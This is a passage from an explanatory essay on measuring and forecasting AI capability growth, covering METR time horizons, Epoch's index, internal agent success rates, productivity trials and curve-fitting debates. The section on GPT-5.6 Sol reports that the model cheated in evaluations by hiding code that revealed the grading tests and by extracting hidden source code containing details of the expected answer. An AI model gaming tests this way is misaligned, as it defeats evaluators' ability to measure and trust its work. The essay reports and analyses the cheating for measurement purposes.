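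Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar is therefore serious. If the same curve continued to a 99% success rate, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about seven seconds. That number isn't reliable, because a few faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%. But a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean someone can hand over five hours of work and stop checking.

### How fast the horizon has grown

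In April 2026 Lee listed METR's 50% horizons for several well-known models, and METR added a value for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

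Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon became 180 times longer in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The figure depends on where the count begins. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America gives the chart's usually quoted doubling time as four months. These differences greatly affect forecasts. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days becomes 13 times longer, while one that doubles every 89 days becomes almost 300 times longer.

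Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The update's title describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". Cost is part of the difficulty, since METR would have to pay several people for weeks or months of work to time a single very long task properly.

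### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch's index doesn't need human working times. It uses the scores that models have already received on many benchmarks, and estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The symbol σ stands for the same S-shaped function that METR uses, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it.

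A model that has taken two tests makes it possible to compare models that have taken only one of them. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have an α of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Model C is therefore four units above Model A, although they have no test in common.

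Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores they had. There were 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius, so they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch rescales the numbers before publishing the index, and GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the published scale.

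A single overall score hides some of the unevenness at issue in this debate. Jaeho Lee split the index by subject for Epoch in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall and scored a record 170 in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167, so a company that chose a programming assistant by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for that work.

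The size of a gap between models on the index is also harder to interpret than their order. A ten-point rise may not reflect the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, because the units depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes and on the S-shaped curve it assumes. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

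To give the units a practical meaning, they compared their capability estimates with METR's results and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

Converted to a time horizon, GPT-4's capability of 1.60 is just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 3 hours. The capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). By this conversion, the time horizon becomes 7.6 times as long each year, doubling about every four months.

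More recent figures give a similar pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says that Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By one common rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

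This agreement between METR and Epoch is weaker evidence than it appears. Ho and colleagues used METR's own horizons to fit the conversion, although they held back about 40% of the models to check it. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will also be strongly correlated, even if they measure different things. And both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

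### Are the human times good enough?

Witkin's harshest criticism is of METR's human baseline. The 97 longer software tasks in the original suite depended on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It also paid them by the hour, so they earned more the longer they took. Witkin considers this unscientific "in the extreme". He does mention that METR paid bonuses for finishing successfully and fast, which would have encouraged speed, and it's hard to know which incentive was stronger.

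He is right that three people per task is too few to measure precisely how long a task takes. But errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the horizon itself. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. An independent check would be useful, since this is a single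 forum post and AI wrote practically all of its code.

The post doesn't rule out one error that could change the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, METR has understated the horizons of recent models most, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. Leaked answers could instead make progress look faster than it was. About 34% of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, and newer models may have seen more of them in training than older models did. The reanalysis covers only the human times, so it can't show whether this happened.

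Marcus and Davis's deeper objection is that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Someone could collect one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another set that take them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each set right. Its horizon would then be 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which set was used. They also point out that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah", and ask where songwriting should go on the chart.

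This objection is a good reason not to use a model's time horizon to predict whether it will succeed at a particular task. A model with a three-hour horizon will fail at some ten-minute tasks and succeed at some that take a week. The objection matters less for comparisons between models, because METR gives them all the same tasks. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 on those tasks, whether or not human completion time is a good measure of difficulty, and Epoch's index, which doesn't use human times, also ranks GPT-5 higher. But the objection does undermine forecasts such as "AI will do month-long projects by such a date", because month-long projects differ from hour-long ones in more than length.

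### Are the tasks like real work?

METR sorted its tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled real work in ways such as giving unclear feedback or requiring the model to search for information. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. The same study found that models had been improving on the messier tasks at much the same rate as on the tidier ones, so the low scores were a reason to expect messy work to lag behind, but little reason to think progress on it had stalled. The models tested dated from early 2025 or before, and a program could score even METR's messiest tasks.

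### What happens near the top of the scale

To find the point at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point, but it had too few hard ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its success rate could start to fall almost anywhere beyond eight hours.

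Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. If horizons double every four months, the top of that range is 15 months of progress ahead of the bottom. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. In May, METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new values, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The obvious remedy is longer tasks, like those METR added in November.

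They won't solve a problem METR ran into in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would later use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

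| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not meaningful |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

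Each way of counting attempts in which a model cheats has a fault. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes the most data where the honest route is hard, because models cheat most there, and METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement was probably sound, but the result isn't independent evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement.

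### What agents do inside OpenAI

The best test of these measures is whether AI can do the work people want done. In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how often AI agents complete tasks from its own researchers without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

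Agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models, with 35% for tasks that involved launching a training run. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could distort the figures in either direction. If researchers stop delegating tasks the agents do badly, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If they delegate harder tasks, the figures will understate real progress. For example, suppose agents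 succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 45%. The agents then improve to 90% and 40%, so researchers start giving them four hard tasks for every easy one. The overall rate is now 50%, only five points higher, even though the success rate on hard tasks has quadrupled.

### Naam's case that the charts are wrong

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed argument that the charts don't match real work, using these figures and similar ones from Google. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons give 80% horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which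 are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI research becomes automated within a few years, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the more important part of his argument, because a fixed gap would only cause a delay. He notes that exponential growth makes up even a 100-fold difference in seven doublings, or 28 months at the pace people usually quote.

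Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, whereas OpenAI's and Google's tasks are the work of specialists who already know the code. METR had estimated that such an expert can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applies, though, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, equivalent to seven or eight months of progress at the usual pace.

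The claim about slow growth depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. We can check this roughly with OpenAI's published success rates by treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), then drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| Horizon in OpenAI's own work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
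|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that agents inside OpenAI could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but the length at 80% success hardly grew. The agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing short ones at nearly the same rate as before. The Decoder noticed the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was fitted to. The October value is close to Naam's 16 minutes, but this is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

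A small share of impossible tasks could produce much of this effect. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of the requests people send it were impossible as written, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks that take 15 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only from four hours to 2.8. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this kind of problem, and he says that the uncertainty about it doesn't change his conclusions much. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive to such failures that a few months of slow growth in it are weak evidence about what the models can do.

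Naam is right that a chart showing a time horizon of many hours is very misleading about how much work a person can hand to an agent without checking it. Seven months of rapid progress on long tasks did little to change that at OpenAI. But his evidence doesn't show that progress in general is slow.

### Value to the people who use AI

A low 80% horizon also doesn't mean that agents are useless. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024, Infobae reported. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher most of a day if its failures are easy to spot, and a researcher can run several agents at once. However, the researchers were judging their employer's product, and the choice was hypothetical. Some of them complained that agents lacked research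 taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. TechRadar noted that work that seemed finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

METR has tried to measure value more directly by comparing what AI and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considered that estimate very uncertain. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about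 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively.

This measure avoids a pass/fail cutoff and includes the cost of failed attempts. But the agents started at a difficult point, because contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and one contest is weak evidence about other kinds of research. Still, the measure shows that an agent can win on small jobs and lose on large ones, which a success rate alone would not show.

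### Do developers get more done?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Even afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's.

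At the time, the best models already had horizons of 40 minutes or more on METR's tasks. The trial therefore showed that a model can do well on a benchmark and still slow people down, at least when they are experts in a large codebase and have high standards for changes to it. It provided much less evidence about beginners or people starting a new project.

METR published a follow-up in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But the trial had become harder to run, because many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

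AI can increase coding much more than it increases the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Stages of the work that AI didn't speed up could explain the difference. If writing code makes up 40% of the work of a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while leaving design, review and testing unchanged, the whole job takes 74% of the time it used to, and a team can put out about 35% more releases. AI could also have led people to write a lot of code they never needed. Downloads didn't rise in line with releases, so at least some of the new software found few users.

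## Does past growth give reason to expect more?

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index have both risen steeply for years. The argument from this trend holds only if the rise continues long enough to matter, and past growth doesn't guarantee that. Exponential growth always stops eventually, as the Brookings commentary pointed out. People need to know roughly when it will stop, but that is surprisingly hard to tell from past data.

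### Why early data can't show the ceiling

People who expect AI progress to level off usually picture a *logistic curve*, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens out at a ceiling. Its formula is

*L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the curve has reached half its ceiling and is climbing fastest. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than the 1 beside it. Dropping the 1 leaves

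*L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)),

which is ordinary exponential growth with no ceiling at all.

Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. The table compares growth without a ceiling to two logistic curves that start in the same place.

| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
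| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After 16 months, the three curves still lie between 13.8 and 16 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so we couldn't tell the curves apart with a measurement that imprecise. But two years later, one curve is 11 times as high as another.

A logistic curve stays close to the matching exponential until shortly before its midpoint. It is 3% below the exponential five doublings before the midpoint, 11% below three doublings before, and 33% below one doubling before. If each doubling takes four months, most of the evidence for a ceiling appears in the last year before the midpoint.

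Someone could look for a falling growth rate instead. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at level *h* is *k*(1 − *h*/*L*), so it has fallen by 20% when the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling. If researchers could show that AI's growth rate had fallen by less than 20%, the ceiling would have to be more than five times the present level. Even then, the curve's midpoint could be only two doubling times away, or eight months.

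A commenter on the LessWrong post *All exponentials are eventually s-curves* argued for using the logistic curve because every exponential forecast will fail at some unspecified time, whereas a logistic forecast at least includes an explicit end to growth. This is right in principle, but in practice the forecaster has to supply the ceiling, and the data contain almost no information about it until late in the curve.

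*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the choice of scale also affects what growth looks like. The same models rise along a straight line on Epoch's index and along an exponential on METR's chart, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends partly on the units.

### The case that the midpoint had already passed

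In February 2026, three University of Pennsylvania researchers challenged METR's extrapolation in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best when it came out. They found that the curve's midpoint, after which it begins to flatten, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve but had put the midpoint far in the future.

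Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizon itself. With that method, a curve that puts GPT-4 at 8 minutes instead of 4 has a squared error of 16, while one that puts GPT-5 at 198 minutes instead of 180, a miss of only 10%, has a squared error of 324. The result therefore depends heavily on the few newest models and hardly at all on the years of growth before them.

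The logistic curve had a far lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But METR hadn't tried to minimise this error, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Later results did not fit the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted midpoint, had a horizon of three hours, so the midpoint value can hardly have been above three hours, or the ceiling above six. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. In a May 2026 essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of plateaus announced too early. There was already a warning in January, when METR listed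 Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at more than five hours.

The second half of the paper has held up better. Ge and colleagues split progress into two parts that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability a model has without working through a problem first. "Reasoning" is the extra ability that developers have added since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first model it had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

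They also proved that the product of several logistic curves with staggered midpoints keeps climbing steeply as long as some of the curves have yet to reach their midpoints, although it climbs more slowly as each one levels off. After the last midpoint, it flattens. A smooth-looking exponential can therefore consist of one-off gains, in which case it continues only while people keep finding new ones. They think METR's forecast depends on breakthroughs continuing to arrive, and they grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade.

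This two-part curve stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, so results from early 2026 couldn't show which was more accurate, and both predicted shorter time horizons than those results showed. METR's long-run trend reaches only about five hours by that July date. After that, the two-part curve's reasoning and base parts could each at most double, so it would level off below 20 hours and probably nearer 10. METR's published time horizons can't show whether growth has flattened since, because its tasks don't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Other evidence suggests it hasn't. GPT-6 Astra kept Epoch's index on its usual path in September, and METR reported in November that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

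Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth remained plausible and that they aimed only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. They succeeded, because the same 15 data points can support a midpoint last year or one far in the future, depending on how the analyst weighs the errors.

Epoch AI used a better method for comparing curves, fitting several to part of the record and checking how well each predicted the rest. That test penalises a curve that bends to fit a few recent points. But it can't detect a ceiling that no model has yet approached, because the data would show no sign of it.

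### What earlier extrapolations would have predicted

Another way to judge extrapolation is to repeat it from an earlier date and see how it turned out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. People then usually quoted a doubling time of seven months, or 207 days. A year contains 365 ÷ 207 = 1.76 such doublings, so the forecast for February 2026 is

60 minutes × 2^1.76 ≈ 204 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

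METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5, or about a year of progress at the assumed pace.

METR changed its methods in the meantime, so the earlier and later figures aren't perfectly comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

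METR then found a mistake in its calculation. It had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported. Its program was supposed to find the curve that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it used a penalised regression, which gives up some of that fit to avoid extreme estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction, made in early March, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

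These revisions moved the figures for the two models by 11% and 17%, far too little to explain a factor of 3.5. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, was also above the forecast. So growth that year was faster than the seven-month trend, at least at a 50% success rate.

METR's summary of the original study, posted on LessWrong as *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, gave only a rough pace of one to four doublings a year. Starting from 60 minutes, that means 2 to 16 hours after a year. Twelve hours is within that range, but an eightfold range after only one year makes this a weak test of the forecast.

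Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on Epoch's index, extending the trend in the best models' scores forward from September 2024. The projection was slightly below the actual scores over the following year. They had deliberately picked the worst possible starting date, just before reasoning models arrived. They also used a method for detecting changes in the growth rate, which found an increase from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The method isn't very reliable, since it falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

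An error that looks slight on Ho and colleagues' scale can look much larger when expressed as a time horizon. By their own conversion, an error of 0.34 units corresponds to a factor of 3.5 in time horizon.

Two forecasts made in 2026 also proved too cautious or look likely to. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast from early in the year that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by December, with an 80% chance of at least 15 hours. Within about a month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with most of the year left.

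The other forecast covered how well models do when they can't write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted time horizons above 7 minutes by 2028 and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the results for Astra, released that September, were consistent with a British government estimate of 30 minutes. The exact value is uncertain because the government figure covers only mathematics and Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the researchers' 37 benchmarks. But a level they had expected around 2030 seems to have arrived within five months of their last data point.

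All four forecasts were too low, but this is weak evidence that extrapolation is a conservative method because the misses aren't independent. The forecasts cover overlapping years and many of the same models, and neither of the first two accounted for the spread of reasoning models. If growth had slowed in 2024 instead, those two would probably have been too high.

A return to the old pace is quite possible. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. If growth then returned to its old rate, later abilities would still arrive earlier than that trend implied.

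### How far ahead a short record can reach

AI has only a few years of consistent measurements, but other technologies have decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing. For each past year, they forecast later costs by extending the recent rate of improvement, using only the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

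They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The average squared error of a forecast is then

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The τ inside the last bracket comes from the future shocks, which nobody can avoid however long the record. The τ²/*m* comes from having misjudged the underlying pace. It grows quickly with distance, but a longer record reduces it. The fraction in the middle allows for having to estimate *K* from the same short record.

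Applying this to AI takes some guesswork, because Farmer and Lafond studied costs and nobody has enough years of data to estimate *K* well for time horizons. They found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, with *K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. A doubling time of 207 days is a yearly rate of 1.22 on their logarithmic scale, which gives a *K* of about 0.95. This extrapolates beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, had a yearly rate of 0.84.

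The forecast that badly missed Claude Opus 4.6 can be used to check the formula. Someone forecasting a year ahead in February 2025 had six yearly changes to work with, so the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 3.8. The actual error was a factor of 3.5, which is about normal for a one-year forecast.

With seven yearly changes, the formula gives these results for forecasts starting now.

| Years ahead | Growth if the 207-day trend continues | Typical error, up or down | Resulting range |
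|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 times | factor of 3.5 | 1 to 12 times |
| 2 | 12 times | factor of 6.4 | 2 to 74 times |
| 3 | 39 times | factor of 11 | 4 to 430 times |
| 5 | 450 times | factor of 30 | 15 to 14,000 times |

About a quarter of outcomes should fall outside even these ranges. A record of this length suggests that horizons will probably be longer in three years, but it gives very little idea how much longer. The uncertainty looks less extreme when stated as a date. At 207 days per doubling, a factor of 11 is about two years of progress, so a forecast that some level will arrive in three years could easily be off by two years.

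The formula can't be used for the faster trend since 2024, because that trend has fewer than three full yearly changes and the formula gives no finite answer when *m* is 3 or below. Breaking the record into months wouldn't solve this, because good months tend to fall in the same year and so aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond found the same kind of dependence between years, which made their actual squared errors roughly twice as large as this formula predicts. The table is therefore too optimistic in that respect.

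The study also has a selection problem. It began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that hadn't improved significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it makes the study more likely to exclude a technology that improved for years and then got worse. In long-range forecasts, progress also turned out slightly slower than predicted. But forecast errors shrank as the records used got longer, up to the 16 years tested in most detail, which suggests that old data usually remain useful.

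Some people prefer to forecast progress from inputs rather than from time. For manufactured goods, that means relating cost to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. So relating AI progress to computing power instead of time may better explain why it happens, but it won't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

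### A trend that lasted and one that stopped

Transistors are the classic example of a trend that lasted. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number on a chip would double every two years. Over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, more than 100-million-fold in total. Anyone who predicted at a random point in those decades that the trend was about to end would almost certainly have been wrong.

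Airliner speed rose quickly for about two decades and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900, a doubling every 14 years. If that growth had continued, today's airliners would fly at about 27,000 kilometres an hour, nearly fast enough to orbit the Earth, but they still cruise at about 900. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines bought few because it burned a lot of fuel and its noise kept it from flying supersonic over most land.

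The speed record for all aircraft went further before it stopped. Alexander describes three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and gave way to a better one. Ge and colleagues suggest the same staggered pattern for AI. The last generation of engine reached a maximum of about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and no government or company wanted to pay for another generation.

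A chart of airliner speeds up to 1958 gives no sign that they were about to level off. An engineer could have foreseen it, though, because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and an economist could have asked whether passengers would pay to go faster. Alexander concludes that the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. For AI, that means asking whether developers can keep increasing the computing power, data and money that have produced the gains.

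People who understand the process can still predict its end too soon. Alexander gives the example of solar power, where official forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but they kept growing. Similarly, in December 2024, Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on the widespread belief that making AI models bigger had stopped working, since no developer had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimate that by then AI had been progressing almost twice as fast as before for eight months. The belief had some basis, because gains from making models bigger had slowed, but overall progress sped up as developers got more of their gains from letting models reason for longer.

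When nobody understands the process, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long again as it already has. A common way to quantify this is to assume that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The chance that a trend of age *a* lasts at least another *r* years is then *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*). METR's data go back to early 2019, so the long trend is almost eight years old. The faster trend began around April 2024.

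| Trend | Lasts another year | Lasts another three years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| Faster growth since 2024 | 73% | 47% |

The answer depends heavily on which trend one chooses. The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people pay most attention to a trend just after spectacular growth, when it may be near its peak. Still, the rule gives about even odds that the recent pace will last until late 2029, which is a useful check on anyone who is sure that growth will stop this year or continue for another 20 years.

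### How forecasters have done

Early AI researchers were overconfident. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

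Past disappointments led funders to cut support for AI research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a harsh review of the field for the British government, which then withdrew much of its funding. American military funding also shrank in the 1970s. Funding recovered in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists, but fell again late in the decade when the systems proved expensive to maintain and easy to break. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

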